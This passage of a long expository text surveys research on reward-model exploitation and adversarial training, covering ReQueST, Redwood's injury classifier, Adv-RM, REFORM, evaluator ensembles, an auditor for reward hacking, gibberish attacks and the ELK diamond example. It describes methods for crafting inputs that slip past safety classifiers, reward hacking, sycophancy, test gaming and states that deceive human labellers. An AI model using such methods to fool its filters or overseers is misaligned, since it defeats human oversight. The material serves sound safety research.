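This beats a single round by βd log k. The peak is also k times as far away and k times as high, because the policy in effect repeats the first part of the same curve k times. A tenfold gain from ten rounds is unrealistic, because the prediction assumes that α and β never change, while a policy that has already improved has less left to gain. Gao and colleagues expect the prediction to fail when k is large. Still, it explains why labels collected during training could be far more useful than the same number collected at the start.

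Experiments support collecting labels during training. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their labels beforehand instead, some of the results were bizarre. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless repetitive rallies. Companies that train language models have also found several rounds of labeling useful. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cites the reports on early versions of Anthropic's Claude and on Meta's Llama 2, but adds that the need for labels on a model's own latest output isn't well documented.

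In 2025, researchers simulated repeated rounds of training in which a gold model labelled the answers of each new policy. With each round, the proxy reward models came closer to the gold model and the policies exploited them less, but the gains shrank. Policies that restarted from the original model each round did reliably well, while those that carried on from an earlier round often failed to recover if they had already over-optimised in that round.

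This supports the reader on the main point, since fresh labels did reduce the exploitation. But it also partly supports Gleave's worry that early mistakes have lasting effects, although the effects here were poor answers and not hidden hostility. As a remedy, Gleave had proposed in the debate that engineers train a policy against the current reward model, have people label its answers, then return the policy to its earlier state and retrain it with the corrected reward model. They would move on only once people approved of the result. This takes more labels and computing, and Gleave suggested using the extra labels and computing to measure how serious the reward model's weaknesses are.

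The nine rounds of attack and defence in Go fit both views. KataGo kept learning to beat the current attacker, which is all the reader's argument needs a reward model to do, but it never became robust. That doesn't matter if engineers discard the reward model after training a policy, but it matters a great deal if they keep it to choose among n answers or to block harmful ones, because users then keep searching for its mistakes while nobody labels what they find.

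## Simulated states and injury stories in which people label the failures a search finds

When engineers collect fresh labels during training, people see an exploit only after the policy has started to use it. That may be tolerable for a chatbot, but a robot would have to drive off a cliff before anyone could label doing so as bad. Two research projects instead searched for overrated cases in advance and asked a judge to label what they found. One searched imagined behaviour in simple games, and the other searched short pieces of fiction.

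### Labels for behaviour that never happened

In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019), Reddy, Dragan and colleagues describe a method called ReQueST, which has three steps.

1. A program moves around an environment at random, and a network learns from the recordings to predict what each action leads to. The network then serves as a simulator.
2. A search uses the simulator to invent short sequences of behaviour, or trajectories. A user labels every step as good, unsafe or neutral, and a reward model trains on the labels. This repeats until the user is satisfied with the model's scores.
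3. An agent plans in the simulator, and the reward model scores its plans.

The reward model estimates the probability of each label and combines the probabilities into a score. In one task, a good step is worth 1, a neutral step 0 and an unsafe step −10. A step that is 90% likely to be good and 5% likely to be unsafe therefore scores 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.

The search looks for four kinds of trajectory:

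- those with very high scores
- those with very low scores, which add examples of danger that ordinary behaviour seldom contains
- those on which four networks, trained from different random starting points, disagree most
- those least like anything the user has already labelled.

The high-scoring trajectories are meant to expose overrated states. The agent will plan by looking for high scores, so the same search shows the user where the agent would go. If the user labels such a trajectory bad, the label corrects the model's rating of a state the agent would have sought out. Labels on random states rarely do this, because bad states with high scores may be very rare. Underrated states matter less, because they only cause the agent to miss an opportunity.

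An unrestricted search can produce trajectories that make no sense to the user. ReQueST therefore looks for the trajectory τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

J(τ) measures one of the four aims, such as a high score, and p(τ) is the trajectory's probability according to the simulator. A larger λ keeps trajectories realistic, much as weaker guidance keeps generated pictures typical. The best λ depends on the task. In a car-racing game, the method worked best when every trajectory followed the simulator. In a navigation task, it worked only when the search could present people with places that the agent couldn't reach in one move.

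### Tests in which a program plays the user

Programs with access to the right answers supplied all the labels in these tests, so the judge could not make mistakes. The test on recognising handwritten digits used only the queries about uncertainty and novelty, while the navigation task and the racing game used all four kinds.

In the navigation task, the agent has to reach a goal area on a square map and avoid a trap. It starts in the bottom left corner during training and in the top right corner, close to the trap, during the test. At first the reward model had only a few demonstrations to learn from, which showed neutral ground in the bottom left and good ground at the goal, further up and to the right. The model extrapolated that ground even further in that direction was better still, so the first high-scoring queries were in the top right corner. The simulated user labelled them neutral,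 and later queries clustered inside the goal.

Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with two methods that show the user only what an agent has done in the training environment. In one, the agent acts at random. In the other, it follows the current reward model, as in the work of Christiano and colleagues. Neither reward model learned about the trap, and the resulting agents got caught in it 75% of the time. ReQueST's reward model identified every unsafe state, and its agent never entered one.

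The comparison gives ReQueST an advantage, because the researchers deliberately placed the trap where the other methods would rarely encounter it. When they tested the digit and navigation models under the training conditions, ReQueST did no better than the other methods and sometimes did worse. The racing game is better evidence because its training and test conditions were the same. ReQueST still won there, mainly because the other methods rarely showed the user a car leaving the road.

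It is less clear how much the high-scoring queries contributed. In the racing game, the low-scoring queries mattered most. In the navigation task, leaving out the high-scoring queries did no harm, while leaving out the queries about uncertainty did. One likely reason the high-scoring queries weren't needed there is that the map is tiny. The novelty queries tended to end up in its corners, so the user would have labelled the overrated corner anyway. That wouldn't work in a space with many dimensions, because a 100-dimensional cube has more than 10^30 corners.

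### Human labels in a learned 3D world

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replaced the simulated user with people. The agent sees an arena from a first-person view and has to eat three apples, one behind a gate. In one version the arena has no walls, so the agent can fall off the edge.

Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena, and a network learned from their recordings to predict what the agent would see next. A contractor then spent eight hours labelling 500 clips of random behaviour, drawing a curve for each to show how well the agent was doing at every moment. The researchers trained a reward model on these curves and used its gradients to find sequences of actions that it scored very high or very low. Labelling 200 clips of these sequences took another two hours.

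The finished agent ate two of the three apples on average and rarely fell. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the correct reward for every apple, ate all three but fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. ReQueST caused 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events during training, depending on the size of the arena, and all of them were slips by contractors while exploring. When the researchers removed the recordings of those slips and collected new labels, the agent was about as safe as before.

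The agent planned by drawing 128 random sequences of actions and following the best one, which is a weak search. The search for errors could follow gradients and was probably stronger, so it had a good chance of finding an overrated state before the agent did. This protection would disappear with a more capable agent unless the search for errors improved too.

The agent did find one exploit. The contractors' curves rewarded being close to an apple, so an agent would have scored highest by standing next to an apple and never eating it. The researchers therefore added a bonus by hand, which the agent received when the predicted reward was high and then suddenly dropped. Such a drop normally meant that the apple had disappeared because the agent had eaten it. Some agents exploited the bonus by walking up to an apple, turning sharply away, looking back and repeating this. The labelled clips were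 unlikely to reveal this behaviour, because the search that produced them maximised the learned reward without the bonus. A search has to maximise the same score as the agent to expose what the agent will exploit.

More labels would probably not have helped much, since the agent's performance levelled off after about 250 clips. Rahtz and colleagues mostly blame the simulator. Apples flickered in and out of view, and long sequences sometimes turned into a jumble of colours. Contractors had instructions to give a neutral score to anything too blurry to make out, so a dangerous state that the simulator drew badly could get a harmless label.

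### A filter for injuries in fiction

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, chose a task that needs no simulator. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues gave a language model three sentences from a piece of fan fiction and had it write the next one. A second, smaller model, the classifier, estimated the probability that somebody was injured in the new sentence. If the estimate was too high, the system discarded the sentence and generated another. The classifier is a learned value model for one kind of badness, and an overrated state is a sentence that describes an injury but gets a low estimate.

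Injuries were an arbitrary choice, but they suited the experiment because people can recognise them without special training. Labellers marked a sentence as injurious if it introduced an injury at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, or revealed that an earlier injury was worse than it had seemed. Illness and death counted too. When labellers were unsure, the researchers trained the classifier to treat the sentence as injurious.

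The filter rejected any sentence with an estimated probability of injury above roughly 0.2%, which also removed about a quarter of the harmless sentences. Readers still liked the filtered stories almost as much as the unfiltered ones, preferring them about 49% of the time. A story can continue in many ways, so the system could discard good sentences without making the stories much worse. Ziegler and colleagues don't expect this to be true of every important task.

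### Three ways to attack the filter

The researchers trained a first classifier on 166,210 labelled examples and then collected attacks on it. They required an attack to score below 5%, rather than the final filter's 0.2%, because the looser limit yielded more examples.

In the first round, contractors wrote their own sentences and watched the classifier's score as they typed. Next, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased what they had written, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that the classifier accepted. In the last round, contractors started from an injurious passage and edited it with a tool that highlighted the words that affected the score most. Clicking on a word showed possible replacements, ordered by how much each would lower the score. This is close to the gradient attack on images, except that a person checks that the text still makes sense and still describes an injury.

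| Source of examples | Number used in training | Share that labellers called injurious |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors without the tool | 1,492 | 46% |
| Paraphrases by GPT-3 | 12,514 | 21% |
| Contractors with the tool | 4,904 | 62% |

The last column shows why the search needed a separate judge. A paraphrase of a sentence about an injury may no longer describe one, so copying the original sentence's label would have mislabelled many paraphrases. Contractors also sometimes submitted sentences that other people didn't think described an injury.

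### Twice as long to find a failure

Ziegler and colleagues then measured how long contractors took to find a new failure, before and after adversarial training. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

Training roughly doubled the time in both cases. The tool helped less than the researchers had first thought. In an informal trial with a single contractor, it had seemed to speed up the search tenfold.

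The remaining failures also seemed milder. One researcher rated ten failures of each classifier without knowing which classifier each one had fooled. In the worst failure of the original classifier, a character lost a hand, while the worst failure of the final classifier was a scene in the afterlife that implied somebody's father had died. Ten examples per classifier and one rater are not much evidence, however.

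Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary text. About 2.4% of the language model's unfiltered sentences were injurious. The original classifier cut this to an estimated 0.003% and the final one to 0.002%, but the uncertainty in either figure is larger than the gap between them. Each classifier missed only two or three of the 2,447 injurious sentences in the test set.

Even the estimate takes some care. A battle scene might lead to injuries in most of its continuations, but the system keeps drawing until one passes, so battle scenes appear in its output as often as any other scene. A simple count of accepted sentences would give them too little weight. The researchers therefore generated 100 further continuations for each opening, found the share a that the classifier accepted, and gave the sentence a weight of 1/a. Then

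failure rate = total weight of accepted injurious sentences / total weight of accepted sentences

If the filter accepts one in 50 continuations of an opening, a missed injury there counts 50 times, so two or three misses can change the estimate a lot.

Measuring much lower rates would be very expensive. To be 95% confident that fewer than one sentence in a million is injurious, someone would have to check about 3 million sentences and find no injury. The labels would also have to be more reliable than they were. Between them, the classifiers missed four sentences in the test set, and the researchers considered only one of those clearly injurious. In one of the other three, a character remarks that Logan didn't look so good last time, which could mean that he was hurt or drunk.

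### Redwood's second look

Later in 2022, Redwood Research published a more critical account of the project, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. Redwood had originally aimed for a system that never produced an injury as far as anyone could tell, and it said it "fell well short" of that aim. It also regretted that its first announcement had been too positive in tone.

After the paper came out, a member of the team spent about 40 minutes with the tool and wrote a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, followed by a garbled remark about patrol vehicles and night-time spying. The classifier assigned it a 0.10% probability of injury, low enough to pass even the strict filter. The sentence clearly describes an injury, so the error is entirely the classifier's, and it remained after three rounds of attack.

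Redwood gives several reasons. Contractors were told to push the score as low as possible while still describing an injury, and the easiest way to do that is to write something borderline. The classifier was therefore trained on many sentences that hinted at injuries and few about exploding eyes. Many contractors also found a trick that worked and kept using it, and the team updated the classifier only once while it was collecting attacks with the tool. More frequent updates might have stopped each trick from working and made the contractors find new ones.

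The classifier also missed kinds of failure that people had already found and labelled. Even with the cut-off raised from 0.2% to 50%, it passed more than 99% of a held-out set of tool-assisted attacks, although labellers had called most of the similar examples in its training data injurious. Redwood thinks the model was too small to learn much from roughly 6,000 such examples.

Redwood also suspects that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier recognising the style of the attacks. A sentence edited word by word to lower a score tends to read oddly, and a classifier can learn to flag odd sentences without getting better at spotting injuries. This would explain why contractors needed twice as long while the failure rate on ordinary text stayed the same. But that rate was already so low that a real improvement might not have been visible.

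Redwood thought better choices might have produced a better result, so it didn't consider the project proof that adversarial training fails. It also concluded that the task was a poor model of the dangers Redwood cares about most. The classifier could let an injury through because it didn't understand the sentence, and a larger model would make fewer such mistakes without being any better aligned. Redwood wanted future experiments to use failures that take skill to commit, because a system can avoid those just by not attempting them.

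### What the searches missed and what they cost

In the 3D arena project, most of the human work went into the simulator, which took 16 times as many hours as the labels. People needed about a minute to label each clip, and a computer did the searching. The injury project needed no simulator, and reading a sentence takes seconds, so most of its human work went into the search. Contractors with the tool took 13 minutes per failure at first and 22 minutes after the classifier's update, so the 4,904 tool-assisted examples must have taken something like 1,000 hours.

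That still takes less work than waiting for failures to turn up by chance. At a failure rate of 0.003%, someone would have to read about 33,000 accepted sentences to find one. But a random sample contains the mistakes that ordinary use produces, whereas contractors could write things that the language model would almost never write. Ziegler and colleagues allowed this on purpose, because a future system might try to get past its filter.

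Each search also had blind spots that more labels would not have removed. ReQueST can't collect labels on anything its simulator can't depict, and a simulator trained on careful exploration may depict disasters badly. The contractors were limited by their imagination and their starting passages. Ziegler and colleagues describe an extreme, invented case in which a model misbehaves only if a scrambled code computed from its input begins with 80 zeros. Someone who studied the network might discover this rule but would need around 10^24 attempts to find an input that triggers it, so a judge would have no example to label. The researchers suggest letting searchers submit other evidence of a flaw, an approach called relaxed adversarial training, but they had not tried it.

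### A judge who recognises the bad case

Both projects assume that people recognise a failure when they see one. Ziegler and colleagues define the problem as one where somebody must be able to detect a failure in any new example, even if checking every output in daily use would be too slow or expensive. They then chose a task for which this was nearly true.

Rahtz and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable for present-day tasks but warn that a future system might tamper with its own reward in ways that people can't recognise. A second version of their arena shows how this could happen. In it, the distance between two red blocks determines the reward that an ordinary reinforcement learning agent receives. That agent pushed the blocks apart, which fixed its reward at a high value, and mostly ignored the apples. The ReQueST agent learned to keep away from the blocks because contractors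 had been instructed to give the lowest possible mark whenever it came near one. Without those instructions, a contractor might have seen nothing wrong with an agent bumping into a coloured block.

Such instructions may be impossible to write for harder tasks. Reddy and colleagues mention running a public transport system and planning a long course of drug treatment, where a user might not be able to tell whether the agent is doing well. They suggest combining ReQueST with methods that help people evaluate complicated behaviour.

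Until such help exists, the search that exposes model errors can also make judge errors worse. Because it looks for high scores, it will also find trajectories that only look good to people, and the user's labels will reinforce those scores. Every high-scoring trajectory will then look fine to the user, who will have good reason to think the reward model is finished.

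## Reward models trained on an attacker's outputs without new human labels

In the searches of imagined games and injury stories, people had to label every failure found. Two methods from 2025 need no new human labels. In both, a program finds responses that a reward model misjudges, and a rule labels them. One rule bases the label on a second reward model, and the other on the kind of policy that wrote the response.

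### An attacker that divides two reward models

In April 2025, researchers at Nvidia and the Georgia Institute of Technology described the first method, Adv-RM, in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*. They train a language model as an attacker. It writes a response y to a prompt x, the target reward model gives the response a score R₁(x, y), and a second reward model gives it R₂(x, y). Both scores use a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The attacker's task is to

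maximise the average of R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y), subject to R₁(x, y) > T(x)

The threshold T(x) is the average score that the target gives to responses to the same prompt from the language model before it was trained as an attacker. In practice, the attacker earns R₁ − λR₂ for a response above the threshold and R₁ − C for one below it, where the constant C ensures that a response below the threshold always earns less. So the attacker has to raise the target's score above the threshold before it gains anything from lowering the second model's score.

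The researchers gave the second model more weight, trying values of 8, 10 and 12 for λ. Rewarding the gap between the two scores would be simpler, but it could reward a response that both models rate as good and disagree only about how good it is.

They then kept only responses that beat the threshold and whose value of R₁ − λR₂ was more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary responses (a z-score above 1.96). If the values follow a normal distribution, about 2.5% of ordinary responses exceed this cutoff.

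With λ this large, passing the filter depends mostly on a low score from the second model, which in effect replaces the human judge. Suppose λ is 10 and the two models' scores for ordinary responses have a correlation of 0.8. The standard deviation of R₁ − 10R₂ is then √(1 + 100 − 16), or 9.2, and a response needs a value above 18.1 to pass. If its score from the target is 1, its score from the second model has to be below −1.7, which is in roughly the lowest 5% of that model's scores for ordinary responses.

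### How often the attacker's responses were bad

The researchers attacked three reward models that did well on RewardBench, a public test. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored the attacker's response higher than an ordinary one but a judge preferred the ordinary one. Four people judged 50 pairs per method without knowing which method had produced which response. Two language models also judged attacks on 128 prompts.

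| Target | Parameters | Success according to people | According to DeepSeek-R1 | According to Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2 | 27 billion | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Reward | 70 billion | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-Reward | 340 billion | 79% | 76% | 82% |

For comparison, people confirmed only 13% to 20% of attacks made by swapping words for synonyms, and 18% to 24% of those from a policy trained too long on the target. The 27-billion-parameter target gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, the 70-billion one to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the 340-billion one to responses without punctuation.

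The 24% figure stands out. Llama 405B belongs to the same family as the model under attack, so the two may share some mistakes. The researchers also warn that the attacks can fool language models used as judges, which makes the measured success rate too low.

In a simulated setting like that of Gao and colleagues, where a large reward model's scores count as the truth, the attacker succeeded on all 128 test prompts even by a strict standard, which required the true score to be in the lowest few per cent for ordinary responses. An over-trained policy met this standard 1.3% of the time. On the training prompts, the attacker met it 93% of the time with extra weight on the second model, but only 16% of the time when both models had equal weight.

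### What two rounds of retraining achieved

The researchers paired each surviving response with an ordinary response to the same prompt that the target reward model scored above average, and marked the ordinary one as better. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the human comparisons, trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

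The retraining used reward models of 8 billion parameters, so the people who confirmed the attacks on the three large models weren't checking the labels used in retraining. In the simulated setting, though, 99% of the attacks on training prompts were confirmed by the ordinary standard when checked against the true scores.

Policies trained on the repaired reward model kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on an ordinary one. In the simulation, their best quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was that their quality declined later. The reward model's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.3% to 84.0%. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

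Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the resulting policies worse. The researchers suspect that the attacks were too similar, so the reward model overfit to them. For the same reason, the failure of the third attack shows only that this kind of attacker can no longer make these two models disagree. A new kind might still succeed, as one did against the defended Go programs.

### A reward model that steers the search for its own mistakes

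*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, July 2025) describes a method called REFORM that needs no second reward model. It starts with two policies. One has learned to write the kind of response that people preferred in the training data. The other has learned from the same data with every preference reversed, so it tends to write the kind that people rejected.

To find bad responses that score well, REFORM lets the second policy write a response one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word). At each step the policy proposes its five most probable tokens, and the reward model scores the text so far with each of them added. The program picks the token t with the highest value of

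r(x, text so far + t) + α log π(t)

Here r is the reward model's score, π(t) is the probability the policy gives t, and α sets how much fluency counts. Reward models learn from complete responses, so their scores for unfinished ones are only a rough guide. The program finds good responses that score badly by using the first policy and steering towards low scores instead.

REFORM labels every response the reversed policy writes as bad, however well it scores. Pathmanathan and Huang applied the search to the 5% of training pairs that the reward model ranked most confidently, because earlier work suggested that these pairs influence it most. They kept a new response if the reward model ranked it and its human-labelled counterpart in the wrong order, then added the corrected pairs to the training data and retrained the reward model from scratch. This increased one dataset from 42,537 comparisons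 to 46,790.

They tested the retrained model by asking a language model to alter good responses in four ways: padding them, capitalising harmful words, repeating harmful phrases and misspelling harmful words. On average, the alterations damaged the retrained model's rankings less than the original's, though the retrained model did slightly worse on capitalisation. Its accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one collection and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Each collection had 512 test pairs, so it lost about three pairs on the first and nine on the second, which could be chance. The model had to be retrained from scratch, because training the existing model on the new pairs alone cut accuracy on the second collection to 51.5%, hardly better than guessing.

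Some of the published examples show why it is useful to find good responses that the reward model underrates. When asked for help with a cyberattack on a bank, the first policy refused in a jumble of capital letters. The reward model scored this refusal at −1.2 and an answer explaining how to carry out the attack at 2.1. An attacker like Adv-RM's, which looks only for overrated responses, would never find this mistake.

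The method also inherits flaws from its data. One prompt asks how to steal personal data, and both human-labelled answers explain how. The search found a misspelled explanation that scored 6.0, while the answer people had preferred scored 3.4. The new pair therefore teaches the reward model that well-spelled advice on stealing data is better than misspelled advice, but not that both are bad.

### Four responses to a question about a damp wall

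Adv-RM assumes that a response is bad if the target scores it high and the second model scores it very low. This assumption can be wrong in two ways. Suppose someone asks what to do about a damp patch on a wall, and four responses receive the made-up scores below. As before, λ is 10, the standard deviation of R₁ − 10R₂ is 9.2, and the threshold T is 0.

| Response | In fact | R₁ | R₂ | R₁ − 10R₂ | z-score | Result |
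|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the source of the water, let the wall dry, then repaint | Good | 0.8 | 0.7 | −6.2 | −0.7 | Ignored |
| Similar advice with gibberish in the middle | Bad | 1.5 | −2.5 | 26.5 | 2.9 | Marked down correctly |
| "Is there a pipe behind it? Turn off the water and ring a plumber." | Good | 1.2 | −2.0 | 21.2 | 2.3 | Marked down wrongly |
| A long, neatly formatted guide to painting over damp | Bad | 2.0 | 1.8 | −16.0 | −1.7 | Missed |

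The third response is good but unusually short, and the second model was trained on few like it. Retraining would lower its score even though the target had scored it correctly. The fourth response gives the worst advice that still reads well, and both models rate its length and layout highly. It has the highest target score of the four, so a policy trained on the target would learn to write it.

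The problem is worse if the fourth response came from the ordinary policy. Since the target scores it above average, it can be used as the preferred response in a pair. The training data would then include a pair in which painting over damp is labelled better than stopping a leak.

The human checks give some idea of how common the first failure is. People did not confirm 17% of the attacks on one of the two larger targets and 21% on the other. Some of those responses may have been about as good as the ordinary ones, so these figures are upper limits on how often a better response was marked down. There is no similar figure for missed responses, because the method discards a response when both models rate it highly. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* acknowledges this limitation.

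Disagreement between models is also a useful signal only when it is large. In the simulated setting, its correlation with true quality was −0.70 for the attacker's responses but −0.05 for ordinary ones. This is evidence for using disagreement to find extreme failures, and against lowering a response's score for every small disagreement.

### Why more models can't reveal an error they all share

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that adding more reward models, however many, can't catch the missed response if the new models make the same mistake. Each model's score can be written as the response's true quality plus that model's error. If the true quality were higher by any amount h and every model's error were lower by h, all the scores would stay the same. The two high scores for the painting guide are therefore equally consistent with a good guide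 that both models judge correctly and a bad one that both overrate. Telling these apart requires information from outside the models or an extra assumption about their errors.

The same algebra shows that models which disagree more can be safer to rely on. Write each error as c + u, where c is common to all the models and u is independent for each one. For two models,

variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/2

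expected disagreement = Var(u)/2

Here disagreement means the average squared distance of the two scores from their mean. If Var(c) is 0 and Var(u) is 1, the disagreement and the error variance are both 0.5. For a second pair of models with Var(c) of 1 and Var(u) of 0.1, the disagreement is a tenth as large, at 0.05, but the error variance is about twice as large, at 1.05.

Real models share many errors. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four reward models reduced error only as much as about 1.5 independent ones would. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a language model trained on the average verdict of four evaluators from different model families, including itself. The trained model still found ways to score well that worked across the evaluators.

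Another learned model is a doubtful source of outside information. When Afrin and Shihab compared two models they had kept out of the group, the models' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on school maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended questions. A program can check the final answer to a maths problem, but even for maths, an audit of 80 pairs of answers was too small to give any useful guarantee. They estimate that a precise audit would need about 100,000 pairs.

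*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) avoids disagreement by using tasks where each reasoning step is either valid or invalid. One model corrupts a correct step, a reward model tries to detect the error, and the step's actual validity determines which model is rewarded. This removes the problem of the painting guide, but only for tasks where validity can be checked.

### Reading the reward model's internal activity

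*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes the most promising successor for open-ended tasks. The method trains an attacker, the Hacker, against a second network, the Auditor. The Hacker is trained to score well on a fixed reward model without being detected. The Auditor uses the reward model's internal activity to estimate the probability that a response is genuinely good.

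The Auditor's good examples are responses that people preferred in the original data and that the researchers also checked against a measure specific to each task. Its bad examples come from the Hacker. These responses score higher than the human-preferred one but change the reward model's activity in a direction other than the one that separates preferred from rejected responses. When a policy trains later, the system multiplies each reward by a power of the Auditor's probability that the response is good, so a suspected exploit receives almost no reward.

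Beigi and colleagues compared this with Adv-RM and with a reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses. The table gives their results for a policy with 8 billion parameters. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and gaming means passing a programming test without solving the problem.

| Training | Sycophancy | Gaming | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 3.8% | 44.8 |
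| Ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 56.9% | 79.2 |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 36.4% | 72.8 |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 32.3% | 70.4 |
| Hacker and Auditor | 36.4% | 18.4% | 78.6 |

They argue that Adv-RM does worse because its two reward models learned the same biases from the same data and so give flattering answers similar scores. That fits the painting guide problem. But better attacks account for only part of the gain. Retraining on the Hacker's responses instead of Adv-RM's lowered sycophancy by 4.5 points, and using the Auditor during training lowered it by a further 6.7 points.

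The Auditor also misclassified about 7% of genuine responses in the sycophancy test. An Auditor trained only on sycophancy or length was little better than chance at spotting gamed programming tests. The Auditor also can't correct errors in the original human judgments. If people preferred flattery in those comparisons, flattery counts as preferred behavior, and Beigi and colleagues list faults in the preference data among the problems their method may not fix.

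### Fresh attacks on repaired models

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) gave a repaired reward model a harder test. They based their labels on the usually safe assumption that a response with random typos, swapped words or an added irrelevant sentence shouldn't score higher than the original. They trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on several such alterations at once, along with small disturbances to its numerical representation of the words.

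They then searched for edits that would make a rejected response score higher than the preferred one, trying up to 256 candidates at each of up to 512 steps. An inserted sentence counted as a success if it raised a preferred response's score at all.

| Attack | Success before retraining | Success after | Average steps before | Average steps after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, and words moved, repeated or deleted | 93.3% | 62.7% | 98 | 276 |
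| Token swaps chosen with gradients | 95.3% | 64.7% | 94 | 272 |
| Plausible replacements proposed by a language model | 99.3% | 97.0% | 49 | 83 |
| Inserted sentence | 2.3% | 0.03% | – | – |

The averages count a failed attack as 512 steps. Retraining made all four attacks harder, but it barely reduced the success of plausible replacements, which the training had not included. Some of those replacements may have improved the response, in which case the higher score was not an error. Training on one kind of attack did not reliably protect against others. Tamber and colleagues point out that a smaller search would have made the retrained model look much safer.

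The repair still helped. With a language model as judge, policies trained on repaired reward models beat those trained on ordinary ones by about 46% to 43% under a weak KL penalty and 46% to 40% under a stronger one. The policies trained on repaired models also stayed closer to the original policy.

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, searched for gibberish that a reward model scores highly. Language models rarely write gibberish, so an ordinary attacker explores little of it. The researchers therefore passed the attacker's output through a fixed code that replaces each token with another chosen at random. The code turns the attacker's sentences into nonsense before the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning gradually finds nonsense that scores well. The attack requires access to the target's score but no second reward model.

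The main target was the reward model ranked first on RewardBench 2, a later version of the public test. It gave an average of 17.5 to answers from OpenAI's GPT-5 and 43.8 to the attacker's gibberish, and all 800 of the attacker's responses scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. Random tokens averaged −3.4 and never won, which shows that the reward model overrates rare patterns that the search found, not gibberish in general.

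An ordinary policy is unlikely to reach these patterns, because it starts from readable text and usually trains under a KL penalty. Zhang and colleagues turned that penalty off, and they leave retraining on the gibberish to future work. Labelling the gibberish would require no second model and hardly any human effort, since every such response is plainly worse than a real answer. Labelling the guide to painting over damp would still require someone who knows about walls.

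## The guarded diamond and the people who label the states

Anyone can give gibberish a low rating, but some bad states would pass a careful inspection. In 2022 a reader of Grace's essay argued that this weakens her comparison between learning faces and learning values. He said that people recognise faces almost perfectly but are much worse at recognising a good state of the world, or a plan that would lead to one. A model that learns to judge states as people do will therefore rate some awful states highly, whether they come from the original training data or are added by adversarial training.

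The argument has six steps:

1. Training makes a value model agree with its labels.
2. The labels come from people, who judge a state by what they can see and understand of it.
3. Some bad states look good to people, even to careful ones.
4. People label those states "good", however the states got into the data.
5. Training therefore teaches the model to score them highly.
6. A system that searches for high scores, or trains against the model, does well by producing them.

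Step 3 fails for faces, because a picture that looks like a face to every careful viewer simply is a picture of a face.

The network that produced Grace's faces also had the advantage of real examples that nobody had to judge. Its discriminator learned to tell generated pictures from photographs, and a photograph is genuine if it came from a camera. Engineers training a generator of good futures in the same way would have no such collection, and would have to build one from futures that people had called good. If some of those only looked good, training would not teach the discriminator to reject similar ones, and the generator would learn to make more of them.

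### Correct and incorrect labels in the same batch

Suppose a value model estimates the probability that a person would call a state good, and a search collects 10,000 states that the model scores at 0.90. People label all 10,000, and engineers retrain the model on the labels.

| Kind of state | Number | Label | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 9,000 | Good | 0.90 | 0.99 |
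| Bad, and people notice | 900 | Bad | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Bad, but people are fooled | 100 | Good | 0.90 | 0.99 |

Retraining raises the share of labels the model matches from 91% to 100%. Among the states it rates highly, the share of bad ones falls from 10% to about 1%. But retraining also raises the model's scores for the 100 deceptive states. If the model scored one of them at 0.01, as it should, the training penalty for that state would rise from 0.01 to 4.6, so further training would push the score back up.

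Someone or something can arrange a bad state to look better than a good one, so a search for the highest score could do much worse than that 1%.

Neural networks can tolerate many wrong labels if the mistakes are random. They can learn to read handwritten digits when every correct label comes with twenty random ones, as long as the correct label is slightly more common than any wrong one. The twenty random labels give each of the ten digits about two, and the correct label brings the correct digit to about three. If most people make the same mistake, as the viewers of the damp flat did, the correct label is no longer the most common.

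### A vault whose owner sees only the video

An AI system may have information about a state that the people judging the state lack. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is about how to extract that information. Paul Christiano had also led the work with human comparisons and simulated robots. The report's main example is an imaginary vault with a diamond in it.

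The vault is full of sensors and machinery that its owner doesn't know how to operate, so an AI system operates them for her. A network called the predictor takes the camera's recording so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera will record next. The owner watches predicted videos and says which look good, and a value model learns from her judgments. The system then searches through many sequences of actions and carries out the one whose predicted video the value model scores highest.

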